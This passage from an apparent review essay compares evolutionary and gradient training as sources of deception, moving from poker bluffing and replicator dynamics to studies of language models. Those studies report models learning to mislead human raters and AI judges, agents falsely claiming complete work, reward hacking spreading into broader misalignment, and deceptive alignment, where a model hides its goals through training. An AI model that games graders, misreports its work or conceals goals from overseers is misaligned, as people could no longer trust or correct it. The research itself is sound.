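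That strategy wins player 2 an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. A player 2 who never bluffs loses at least 1/18 per hand against an opponent's best reply. Player 2 therefore does worse by playing honestly, even though nobody is ranking the players.

Player 1 has a range of equilibrium strategies. If player 1 bets a king with probability γ, the equilibrium requires betting a jack with probability γ/3 and calling with a queen with probability (1 + γ)/3. Since γ can be anything from 0 to 1, player 1 can bluff with anywhere from none to a third of jacks and get the same average payoff.

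Kuhn also varied the size of the bet.

| Bet, as a multiple of the ante | How often player 1 bets a jack | How often player 2 bets a jack after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | Anything from 0 to 33% | 33% |
| 1.5 | Never | 43% |
| More than 2 | Never | Never |

As the stakes rise, player 2's bluffing rate climbs from 20 per cent to 43 per cent, then falls to zero because a called bluff loses too much when bets are large. This is a good simple illustration of the view that the game determines how much players deceive, since only the stakes change and the calculation doesn't depend on how either player learned.

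### From population shares to policy gradients

The calculation shows where learners could settle. To show that different learners head for the same place, theorists compare their equations of motion.

Imagine a large population of agents in player 2's seat, each of which either always bets a jack or never does. Agents that earn more than average leave more copies. The standard equation for this process, the replicator dynamics, is

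dπ(a)/dt = π(a) [u(a) − ū]

where π(a) is the share of the population that plays action a, u(a) is that action's expected payoff and ū is the population's average payoff.

Borgers and Sarin (1997) showed in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* that a single learner can also follow the replicator equation. In the simplest version, payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After earning u from an action, the learner moves that action's probability a fraction λu of the way towards 1 and shrinks the other probabilities to match. Action a therefore gains when the learner chooses it and loses when the learner chooses another action. Averaging over these cases gives an expected change of λπ(a)[u(a) − ū], which is the replicator equation multiplied by the step size λ. As λ shrinks towards zero, the random fluctuations average out and the learner follows the equation.

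The translation changes what π means. In the population, a third of the agents may always bluff with a jack, while a single learner bluffs a third of the time it holds one. An opponent who meets a random member of the population faces the same odds of a bluff as one who meets the learner. But a count of agents that ever bluff would include a third of the evolved agents and all of the gradient-trained ones.

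For a neural network the link to policy gradients goes through the softmax function. The network gives each action a number called a logit, y(a), and the action's probability is e^y(a) divided by the sum of e^y(b) over all actions b. When the logits change, the probabilities change according to

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) [dy(a)/dt − Σ π(b) dy(b)/dt]

If each logit changes at a rate equal to the action's advantage, u(a) − ū, the sum vanishes, because advantages average to zero under the agent's own policy, and the replicator equation remains. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* that this rule amounts to a natural policy gradient at the network's output. A natural gradient measures step size by how much the action probabilities change, whereas an ordinary gradient uses the change in the parameters.

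The ordinary policy gradient changes each logit at a rate of π(a)[u(a) − ū], and the extra factor of π(a) slows changes to actions the agent rarely takes. If an agent can only bluff or pass, bluffs with probability p, and gains d more from bluffing than from passing, the replicator dynamics changes p at a rate of p(1 − p)d and the ordinary gradient changes it at 2p²(1 − p)²d. The two rates always have the same sign and are zero at the same points, but when p is 1 per cent, the ordinary gradient is about fifty times slower. A profitable bluff that has become rare can therefore stay rare through a long training run, which would look like a preference for honesty.

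Many poker programs learn from regret, meaning how much better an action would have done than the agent's actual play. Hedge, a basic algorithm of this kind, makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its accumulated payoff. Hennes and colleagues note that this is a discrete-time version of the replicator dynamics. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which underlies the strongest poker programs, runs a regret learner at every decision point in the game. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a paper on a software library for games research, notes that the replicator-style update can serve as that learner, and that CFR is still guaranteed to converge if the program stores a separate entry for each situation. *Efficient evolutionary dynamics with extensive-form games* (2013) gives a purely evolutionary method for games with several moves, which follows the same path as the standard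 replicator dynamics but uses exponentially less time and memory.

### Mutation as a noisy slope

The replicator equation describes the shares of actions or strategies. Neuroevolution changes a network's parameters, so its link to gradients needs a separate argument.

For evolution strategies the argument is short. Let f(θ) be the reward of a network with parameters θ, and let J(θ) be the average reward of its copies after the program adds random noise σε to them, where σ sets the size of the noise. The slope of J is

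∇J(θ) = (1/σ) · average of f(θ + σε) ε

The right-hand side is the reward-weighted noise that ES sums at each step, so ES follows the slope of a smoothed version of the reward. As σ shrinks, the smoothing disappears and ES approaches ordinary gradient ascent.

Mutation followed by selection leads to something similar. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a procedure that adds random noise of variance σ² to all of a network's parameters x and then compares the loss U (the error that training tries to reduce) before and after. It keeps the mutation if the loss has not risen. If the loss has risen by ΔU, it keeps the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU), so a higher β means stricter selection. Mutations are equally likely in all directions, but the procedure throws out more of the uphill ones, and the network drifts downhill.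 For small mutations, the average path obeys

d⟨x⟩/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∇U(x)

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. If the procedure accepts no increase in loss at all, the drift still points down the slope, but its speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is. None of this requires a population, since the procedure mutates a single network.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the result by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. The average of 1,000 evolutionary runs closely followed gradient descent for a network with 90 parameters, as did the average of 100 runs for a network with 7,489 parameters.

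Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, proved a related result for algorithms that try many random changes and keep the best one without combining it with others. On a smooth loss, the update these algorithms make converges to that of stochastic gradient descent, the standard gradient method that uses small batches of data, as the number of trials approaches infinity and the step size approaches zero. The result covers the simple genetic algorithm that Such and colleagues used on Atari games.

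Both mutation results assume a fixed loss. In a game the opponent also learns, so the loss keeps changing, and the correspondence holds only over periods short enough that the opponent stays roughly the same. Within those limits, the results give no reason to think that mutation favors deceptive networks over honest ones with the same score.

### Relative scores in a two-player contest

Relative fitness might still encourage deception even if the update rule doesn't. In a two-player zero-sum game it can't add anything, because one player's gain is the other's loss. If the payoffs are u₁ and u₂ = −u₁, then

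u₁ − u₂ = 2u₁

In two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a player's lead over its opponent is twice its own payoff. Doubling every score does not change which strategy is best or how a genetic algorithm ranks the candidates, and it only makes a gradient learner's steps twice as long. Scoring agents relative to their opponents therefore adds no new incentive to bluff, which absolute payoff already rewards.

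With more than two players, the effect of relative scoring depends on which players are compared. If N players share a zero-sum game and each is scored by its payoff minus the mean payoff of all the others, that score is N/(N − 1) times its payoff, so its incentives are again unchanged. Incentives do change if only the top player survives. In some three-player versions of Kuhn poker, one player can shift winnings between the other two without reducing its own, and could use this to reduce the winnings of whoever is ahead.

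The spite effect needs a game in which both sides can gain or lose together. For example, suppose two agents each know where some food is, and each can either tell the other the truth or mislead it. If both are honest, they earn 4 each, and if both mislead, they earn 2 each. If only one misleads, it earns 3 and the honest agent earns nothing. When its partner is honest, an agent that maximises its own payoff does best by being honest, since it earns 4 instead of 3, but an agent that maximises its lead over its partner does best by misleading, since it finishes 3 ahead instead of tied. As in the earlier examples of spite, this incentive to mislead disappears in larger populations.

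An experiment on two-player poker therefore can't show whether relative scoring encourages deception. The zero-sum argument also can't be used to defend relative scoring in markets, negotiations or foraging, where the total payoff is not fixed.

### Cycling, averaging and what learners do

In theory, evolutionary and regret-based learners are drawn towards equilibrium, but they don't necessarily settle there. Suppose the agents in player 2's seat bluff too often. Opponents who call with queens start to do well, and calling spreads. Bluffs then lose money and become rare, so calling stops being profitable and declines, and the bluffers return. The replicator dynamics can circle the equilibrium indefinitely in games like this. In a two-player zero-sum game, the population's average mix of strategies over time converges to the equilibrium if that equilibrium uses every available strategy.

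The average strategy may not match that of any agent that existed during training. A developer who stops training and releases the latest network gets an agent from one point on the cycle, and that agent may bluff with far more or far fewer than a third of its jacks. Two methods with identical averages could produce different released agents just because training stopped at different points.

The ordinary policy gradient lacks even the guarantee about averages. Hennes and colleagues found that in a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, its average did not converge to the equilibrium, while the replicator dynamics' average did. They then trained neural networks on Kuhn poker, a larger game called Leduc poker, and a bidding game. They started each method from 40 random initialisations and reversed the rewards partway through to make adaptation harder. Averaging many neural networks is complicated,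 so they used an entropy term, which discourages predictable play and helps the current policy settle. The replicator-style update approached equilibrium faster than the ordinary gradient in all three games and finished closer to it. They measured how much a player could gain by switching to a best reply. In Kuhn poker, a small gain implies that player 2 bluffs at close to the equilibrium rate.

A genetic algorithm also learned to bluff. *On self-play computation of equilibrium in poker* (Goykhman, 2018) compared one with CFR, starting both from random strategies. In the main game, John von Neumann's model of poker, each player receives a random number between 0 and 1. The first player may bet, and the second can only call or fold. At equilibrium, if the bet equals the pot, the first player bets with the top two-ninths of hands and bluffs with the bottom ninth. Both algorithms came close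 to equilibrium, and since the first player has only one equilibrium strategy, they must have bluffed in nearly the same way. In a second game with real cards, the genetic algorithm gave noisier results.

In *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games*, Guazzini and Vilone (2009) gave agents very simple learning rules. The agents still came to bluff, and the best bluffer usually won.

In *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025) trained two agents against each other for 100,000 games of Leduc poker, extended to a full 52-card deck. One agent used counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), and the other was a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns by gradient steps to predict what each action will earn and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. They then logged another 100,000 games and counted a raise as an attempted bluff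 if the player held a low card and no pair. A second, statistical definition gave lower counts. CFR attempted more bluffs under both definitions, but the two agents' bluffs succeeded at similar rates, and the researchers concluded that bluffing is a feature of the game, not of the algorithm.

The result supports only half of that conclusion. Both agents bluffed, but the two algorithms produced different rates of bluffing in the same game. The similar success rates are weaker evidence than they look, because each agent's success depended on how often the other agent folded. The researchers also acknowledge that training was too short to guarantee equilibrium play, so the gap in bluffing might have closed with more games. Neither agent was trained by evolution, so the study is relevant to evolutionary methods only through the equivalence between regret learning and the replicator dynamics.

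### Where the update rule matters

The equivalences all hold in some limit, and practical algorithms often run a long way from it.

ES departs from the ordinary gradient when the noise is large. Lehman and colleagues showed this on an artificial landscape where a ring of reward surrounds a hole with zero reward. With little noise, ES settled on the edge of the hole, much as an ordinary gradient method did. With a lot of noise, it settled in the middle of the hole, because most of the noisy copies landed on the ring.

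The same effect could determine whether training favours honesty or deception. In an invented example with one parameter, an honest policy sits on a broad bell-shaped peak of height 10 and width 1, and a deceptive policy sits on a narrow one of height 12 and width 0.1. With noise of 0.01, the deceptive peak has the higher average, 11.9 against 10.0. With noise of 0.1, its average falls to 8.5, while the honest peak's hardly changes. Large noise therefore favours whichever policy requires less precise tuning. Whether that is more often the honest or the deceptive policy is an empirical question.

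The mutation results hold only for small steps, and the result for picking the best of many changes also requires an enormous population. In a network with a million parameters, the best-aligned of 1,000 random directions makes an angle of about 89.8 degrees with the slope. A GA with a population of 1,000 therefore moves mostly sideways, with a slight drift uphill. Whitelam and colleagues recovered the gradient path by averaging over many runs, which cancels the sideways movement. In one of their tests, with looser selection, individual runs looked little like that path. A developer usually trains one agent or a few, and a single run may reach a different solution from the one gradient descent would have found.

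Recombination also breaks the correspondence, because a child that takes half its parameters from each of two parents can end up far from both, which violates the small-step assumption. Kucharavy and colleagues exclude such algorithms from their theorem. They also exclude ES because it combines the results of many trials, although ES does estimate the gradient of a smoothed objective.

The training method matters most in games with several equilibria. In Kuhn's game with equal bet and ante, the payoffs fix player 2's bluffing rate but allow player 1 any rate between zero and a third, so the learning process determines which rate player 1 ends up with. Goykhman observed a similar effect in von Neumann's game, where the second player has many equally good calling strategies. The genetic algorithm typically found the one that gained the most from the first player's mistakes, while CFR ended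 up at a random one. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* shows more generally that even a tiny chance of agents using a second learning rule can move a population to a different equilibrium.

In poker, all equilibria are worth the same to each player, but in other games they can differ in whether anyone is honest at all. In the earlier example of agents that can tell each other where food is, if half start out honest, honest agents get an average payoff of 2 and misleaders get 2.5, so misleading spreads under the replicator dynamics until everyone does it. A policy gradient in self-play has the same outcome, because with two actions it always moves in the same direction as the replicator dynamics. If more than two thirds of the agents start out honest, both lead to complete honesty.

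Suppose a genetic algorithm scores each of 100 such agents on one random meeting and copies the top 20. About 25 of the 100 will be honest agents that happened to meet another honest agent. They score 4, which no misleader can match, so they fill all 20 places, and the next generation is entirely honest apart from new mutations. In the earlier example with the same cut, the deceivers took over because they had the highest possible score.

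## The view that gradient training misleads at least as readily

An agent that trains alone has no opponent to deceive, but an evaluator still scores its work. The evaluator may be a person, a model that imitates people's ratings, or a program that runs tests. If the evaluator makes mistakes, the agent can raise its score by doing better work or by making poor work look better. Some researchers therefore expect ordinary gradient training to produce misleading agents without any population or rivals, and they can cite language models that developers have already trained this way.

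### Answers that people find more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on a reward that imitates human judgements. They used proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method, to train two models with 7 billion parameters each. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and a separate model fitted to people's ratings supplied its reward. The other wrote programs and earned its reward when a program passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

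The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Rise in overall approval |
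|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The trained question-answerer invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programmer wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test that the students wrote, although it had never seen those tests. When Wen and colleagues used gradient training to reward true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, so the flawed reward was responsible. The people who were fooled had played no part in the training, so tricks that worked on a rough imitation of human judgement also worked on humans.

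### Judges and false reports

Developers often use a language model as the judge when a task has no answer key. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models with GRPO on school mathematics problems, using a fixed judge that was shown each solution but not the correct answer. When a 0.5-billion-parameter model was trained with a 3-billion-parameter judge, the judge's acceptance rate on new problems rose from 57 to 91 per cent, while the model's accuracy fell from 33 to 25 per cent. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47 to 58 per cent and accuracy stayed at 33 per cent, though this judge still accepted a neat solution that gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. As a control, Wang rewarded correct answers directly. This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about five points but gave the 0.5-billion-parameter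 model no detectable gain, so the smaller model's failure to improve cannot be attributed entirely to the judge.

More elaborate judging doesn't reliably prevent models from learning to mislead the judges. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a self-play experiment in which three judges together determined the reward, and their combined acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.2 to 73.3 per cent with no change in accuracy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to produce adversarial outputs, which also scored well on Arena-Hard, a common chatbot benchmark.

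False claims that an answer makes about itself are closer to deception than a wrong sum, which may be an honest mistake that the judge missed. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports many such claims. The researchers trained models to answer science questions while a judge checked each answer against a list of criteria. One model started by imitating complete answers from a larger model that could see the criteria. Another started by matching the larger model's word-by-word probabilities on its own drafts. Both then received the same kind of GRPO training. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2 per cent of the first model's answers for claims about their own correctness or compliance, against 1.7 per cent of the second's. The judge gave full marks to one answer that claimed to contain a full derivation but had none. When the researchers told the judge to ignore such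 claims, the first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the imitated answers already contained some claims of compliance, which reinforcement learning then made more common. The same update rule produced very different amounts of false reporting from different starting points. A fair comparison of gradient training with evolution would therefore have to start both from the same model.

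Commercial agents also misreport their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough for each model to take in at once. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8 per cent of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed that its review was complete, and in another 27.5 per cent it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the planted faults, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had opened every file.

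Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards the appearance of completion, but they tested finished products and did not vary the training. They cite OpenAI, which blamed similar false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The company's later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews.

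### How training finds a blind spot

Policy gradients may be especially good at finding an evaluator's mistakes because they compare different answers to the same question. Suppose an evaluator gives a reward of 1 for a false claim of success on one question in a hundred, where an honest admission of failure gets 0. If one of eight answers in a GRPO group for that question makes the false claim, its advantage is +2.65 and each honest answer's is −0.38. If a genetic algorithm instead scores each network on all hundred questions, the false claim adds only 0.01 to a network's average score. When the network has an even chance of getting each of the other questions right, luck alone moves that average by about 0.05, so selection will often fail to favor networks that make the false claim.

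Small differences in reward can also have large effects. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a false claim that earns 0.51 when an honest answer earns 0.50 gets the same advantage as one that earns 1 when an honest answer earns 0, provided nothing else affects the scores.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, examined how narrow the margin can be, using a version of GRPO without that division. In one of their tasks, a model reads a program and either declares it correct, which pays b without any check, or declares it buggy and supplies an input that exposes the bug, which pays r if a checker confirms it. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff. If honest attempts succeed with probability p, and k of the n sampled answers are bluffs, the expected advantages are

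bluff: ((n − k)/n) · (b − pr)

honest attempt: (k/n) · (pr − b)

Any group that contains both kinds of answer therefore favours bluffing if b is even slightly greater than pr. With b = 0.75, r = 1, p = 0.7 and an even split, a bluff's expected advantage is just 0.025.

Most of their runs used a logic task with the same structure and a model of 3 billion parameters. In one set, the average reward for an honest attempt was initially 95 per cent of that for a bluff. When the program rewarded honest attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate, all four runs ended in almost constant bluffing. When it rewarded honest attempts only if they were valid, honesty first fell and then recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent in all four runs, because the model got better at the honest task. Across seven combinations of task and model, no run ended in bluffing if honesty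 had the higher average reward from the start.

The bluffing models' internal activations still carried information about what was true. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to a model's activations before training, then applied it to ten models that had come to bluff. It still ranked true cases above false ones 92 to 99 per cent of the time. But the activations had shifted, so the classifier misclassified 55 to 98 per cent of the false cases at its original cut-off.

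The replicator dynamics would also depend on whether b exceeds pr, so this bluff should spread through a large evolving population under the same conditions. Keeping only the top scorers favours gambles, so it could favour honesty here, because the honest attempt is the gamble. In the example above, a bluff always scores 0.75, while an honest attempt scores 1 seven times in ten, so successful honest attempts would take the top places.

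Credit assignment in language models is also cruder than the argument implies. GRPO usually gives a whole answer one score, so every part of a high-scoring answer becomes more likely, including a false claim that did not contribute to the score. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which an environment rejected an agent's delivery. In one, the agent acknowledged the error, and in the other, it claimed to have delivered already. Both agents later completed the approved delivery and received full reward because the verifier checked only the outcome. Equal rewards do not push the gradient toward either report. An evaluator's failure to detect deception encourages it only if honest answers score lower, as they would if a grader marked down an agent for admitting that it had skipped some files.

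Not every rewarded mistake becomes a general habit. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, ran GRPO 814 times on models that answered factual questions or said "I don't know". On the training questions, a judge accepted its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, so the models had mostly memorised individual answers. Features that fit any question carried over much more easily. When a grader rewarded long answers, the models also gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This suggests that a general technique, such as announcing that all the criteria have been met, will carry over to new questions more than any particular falsehood.

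A judge's doubts about a category of questions also affected the model's answers to other questions in that category. One judge rejected eleven of a model's twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The trained model then said "I don't know" when asked about 98 per cent of the other former-state capitals it had known. When Yue and Vance blocked those words, it correctly named 94 per cent of the capitals it had claimed not to know. This is concealment in the broad sense, since a user would have wanted the answer. But training reinforced it because the judge was wrongly suspicious, and the model didn't have to mislead anyone to be rewarded.

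### An evaluator is not a competitor

These experiments show that an agent can learn to mislead without a population. They cannot show that gradient training teaches this more readily than evolution, because none of them includes an evolved model. A genetic algorithm that used the same judge would also give higher scores to networks whose false claims the judge believed. The hypothetical hundred-question example gives a reason to expect the genetic algorithm to find rare tricks more slowly, but this would matter less for a trick that worked on every question.

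Misleading an evaluator, like misleading a user, benefits an agent even if no rival loses anything. It may also take different skills from misleading a competitor. An agent that has learned to exaggerate its work to a judge hasn't practiced sending a rival to the wrong place, and may not be able to do it.

Whether the target can adapt also matters. The judges in Wang's mathematics experiments stayed fixed, so a trick that worked once kept working. Competitors can learn to ignore false signals, as Floreano's robots partly did. Success against a fixed judge may therefore overstate how well the same training would teach an agent to deceive an opponent that is also learning.

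### From cheating to wider misalignment

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a November 2025 paper by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, suggests that cheating an evaluator can change more than how an agent handles that evaluator, so fixing the evaluator may not be enough. As Smyth and colleagues summarise the study, reward hacking learned in production coding environments led to broad misalignment. Standard safety training removed the misalignment in chat-style tests but not when the model acted as an agent.

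*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) revisits the problem using 103 coding tasks whose tests are deliberately wrong. A model can pass by stopping the program before the tests run or by writing the expected outputs into the code. A control model trains on a version with those loopholes closed. Before this training, the researchers gave models about 56,000 synthetic documents describing reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this did not prevent the wider misalignment.

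Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked more directly at what drives such behaviour. They took snapshots of o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents said that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late snapshot broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that graders reward completion, and 9 per cent if it had learned that they reward honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

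The late model's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it had been led to believe about the grader, more so than in the earlier snapshot. The result comes from one model's training history, and OpenAI did not release the snapshots. It still goes beyond the judge experiments, because the model responded to what it had read about a grader in documents. Repeating a phrase that had earned reward would not produce that pattern.

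### Deceptive alignment

A model that seeks a grader's approval may have no other goal. **Deceptive alignment** is the hypothesis that a model does have another goal and behaves well in training so that developers will deploy the model without changing that goal, after which it can pursue the goal freely. The essay *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* argues that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) tends to produce deceptively aligned models.

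The essay first argues that a model picked at random from all those that perform perfectly in training would probably be deceptive. A model might do what training rewards because it has exactly the intended goal, or because its goal is to follow whatever its developers intend, but few possible goals fit either description. Almost any long-term goal, however, could give a model a reason to cooperate until training ends.

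The second argument is that a model may learn enough to act as if it had the intended goal before training has finished correcting its actual one. Correcting a slightly wrong goal brings less reward as the goal improves, because the remaining errors affect fewer cases. Once the goal agrees with the intended one 99 per cent of the time, further correction brings about a hundredth of the reward it did at first. Meanwhile, better knowledge of the world keeps improving performance, and that knowledge eventually includes how training works.

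Critics reply that gradient descent makes whichever small change helps now, while deceptive alignment needs several things at once. A simple version of the problem has two quantities: a, the model's awareness that it is in training, and g, how far its goals reach beyond the current training episode. If deception adds a × g to the reward, then the slope with respect to a is g, and the slope with respect to g is a. When both quantities start at zero, both slopes are zero, so the gradient increases neither.

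The essay answers half of this. A model that predicts text has to learn about machine learning anyway, so *a* will grow without any help from deception, and the slope towards longer goals then becomes positive. The critics doubt that a slightly longer goal would help, because it has to reach past the end of training before patience is useful. Until then, caring about later episodes only distracts the model from earning reward in the current one. On their view, training would have to go through a period of worse performance to reach the deceptive solution. The essay suggests that long-term goals might arise without being rewarded, because a rule such as "get apples" is simpler than "get apples in this episode only".

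The two sides also disagree about whether training would correct a model's goal before the model became deceptive. Critics point out that a language model already understands instructions and ordinary ethics before reinforcement learning starts, so training only has to tie its behaviour to ideas it already has. Examples in which a wrong goal leads to bad behaviour would then correct the goal before the model had any reason to hide it. The essay replies that such examples also teach a deceptive model what its trainers want, and so reward deceptive and non-deceptive models equally. That reply works only if the model is already deceptive when it is trained on those examples.

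Recent evidence has weakened one part of the critics' case, because a lack of awareness no longer looks like much of an obstacle. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found explicit reasoning about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts from their o3 snapshots. They did not show that the models had goals extending beyond training, and their method deliberately does not distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect something else.

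Switching to an evolutionary search would affect the two sides differently. The argument from the number of deceptive goals doesn't depend on gradients, and a genetic algorithm whose changes mostly leave fitness the same may come closer to a random draw from good networks than gradient descent does. But even if there are many deceptive goals, few parameter settings may produce them, and neither kind of search usually starts from a random network. The argument is therefore weak evidence under either method.

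The critics' objection depends much more on the update rule. With small mutations, evolution follows the slope on average and gets stuck where gradient training does. A large mutation or a recombination could raise awareness and lengthen goals in one step, skipping the stretch of worse performance, and selection would keep the result if it scored well. ES wouldn't gain this advantage in the simple a × g example, because independent noise in the two quantities averages out and leaves the slope unchanged. ES could gain it if deception improved the score only above some threshold that a few of the noisy copies reached.

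A genetic algorithm also copies the agents it selects, so an agent that behaved well during selection would pass on its other goals unchanged except by mutation. Gradient training keeps adjusting the same network and may alter those goals. However, large random changes usually damage a big network, so a mutation that produced a capable, patient deceiver in one step might be too rare to matter.

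## The view that populations can keep signals honest

Even if evolution produces a deceiver more easily than gradient descent does, the deceiver has to keep succeeding. Unlike a fixed judge, the listeners in a population can learn or evolve. Every successful lie gives an advantage to listeners who don't believe it, so a lie loses value as it spreads. Biologists use this argument to explain why animals pay attention to each other's signals even though so many could gain by lying.

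### When listening stops paying

Suppose a listener can either follow a signal or ignore it. Following an honest signal gains b, following a false one loses l, and ignoring a signal changes nothing. If a share q of signals are false, a listener who follows them earns on average

(1 − q)b − ql

which is positive as long as q is less than b/(b + l). If b is 3 and l is 1, listeners should keep following until 75 per cent of signals are false. Beyond that point, listeners who ignore the signals do better and spread. Lies then stop paying and become rarer, until following pays again.

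The limit on false signals can be very high. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, a study of capuchin monkeys, points out that false signals can remain common when ignoring a true one is much more harmful than following a false one. If an animal loses 19 times as much by ignoring a real alarm as by fleeing from a false one, it should tolerate up to 95 per cent false alarms. Scott, Kiers and West (2025), in *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks*, mention fork-tailed drongos, birds that warn meerkats of predators but occasionally give a false alarm and steal the food the meerkats leave behind.

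At the limit, listeners earn no more by following signals than by ignoring them. The argument therefore predicts that listeners who adapt won't stay much worse off than if they received no signals, which is a weaker claim than that most signals will be honest.

A fixed listener cannot learn to ignore unreliable signals. If it follows every signal, a lie earns the same reward whether one signal in a hundred is false or all of them are, so training can push the share of lies to 100 per cent. A lie detector gives only partial protection. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that models trained with a lie detector lied much more when the detector caught a smaller share of lies.

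Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, modelled what happens when both sides evolve. A sender sees a coin toss and reports the result, and a receiver believes or disbelieves the report. The sender wins if the receiver gets the result wrong. Let x be the share of senders who lie and y the share of receivers who believe. If both sides have the same amount at stake, the replicator equations are

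dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = −y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

Liars spread while more than half of the receivers believe the reports, and believers decline while more than half of the senders lie. The turning point is one half because a receiver who disbelieves a false report about a coin toss knows the true result. These equations assume an infinite population, in which the shares of liars and believers cycle around 50 per cent indefinitely. In a finite population of any size, the cycling ends when chance eliminates one strategy among the senders and one among the receivers. The average time this takes grows only in proportion to the population's size.

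### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, does not commit the sender to anything and cannot be verified, as the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) explains. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information such messages can carry when the sender and receiver want different things. In their standard example, the sender sees a number x between 0 and 1, and the receiver chooses an action y after reading the sender's message. The receiver wants y to equal x, while the sender wants y to be higher than x by d. The receiver's payoff is −(y − x)², and the sender's is −(y − x − d)².

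Complete honesty can't last in this game, because if the receiver took every report at face value, the sender would gain by adding d to it, and the receiver would then learn to subtract d. Vague messages can last. When d is 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, one for numbers below 0.3 and one for numbers above. The receiver responds with the middle of the indicated range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender who sees exactly 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so either message suits it equally well. Senders who see lower numbers prefer the low message, and those who see higher numbers prefer the high one.

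If d is 0.05, three messages are possible. Once d reaches 0.25, no message carries any information, which economists call babbling. *The Confidence Game* (2026) gives the general result that messages become less informative as the two sides' aims diverge, until they convey nothing.

In all of these equilibria, the receiver correctly understands what each message means. The theory therefore predicts that a conflict of interest will lead senders to conceal information when receivers understand their incentives, and that lies will succeed only until receivers gain that understanding.

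Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, replaced the sender with a reinforcement-learning program and had the receiver respond perfectly to the program's current behavior. They proved that when the two sides' aims differ by more than a small amount, the program never settles into any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. In simulations with d at 0.1 and 0.2, it kept exaggerating by learning to send, for each number below a cut-off, the message that belonged to a higher number. The receiver discounted that message, and the program switched to another. The receiver still learned more from these shifting exaggerations than it would have in the best fixed equilibrium, and both sides earned more. The program's message probabilities approximately follow the replicator equation with an added term for exploration, so a large evolving population of senders facing the same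 receiver should behave similarly.

### Signals that are costly to fake

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that animals can trust some signals because producing them burdens the sender, an idea known as the handicap principle. Alan Grafen later restated it in terms of game theory, as *Information-theoretic models of deception* recounts. Suppose a favourable response benefits any sender by 2, and producing the signal harms a strong animal by 1 and a weak one by 3. A strong animal gains 1 by signalling and a weak one would lose 1, so only strong animals signal.

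Signals can stay honest without a cost to the strong animal. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* presents a model in which honest signals are stable even when they cost the sender nothing or benefit it. In the example above, signalling could be free for strong animals as long as faking costs weak ones more than 2.

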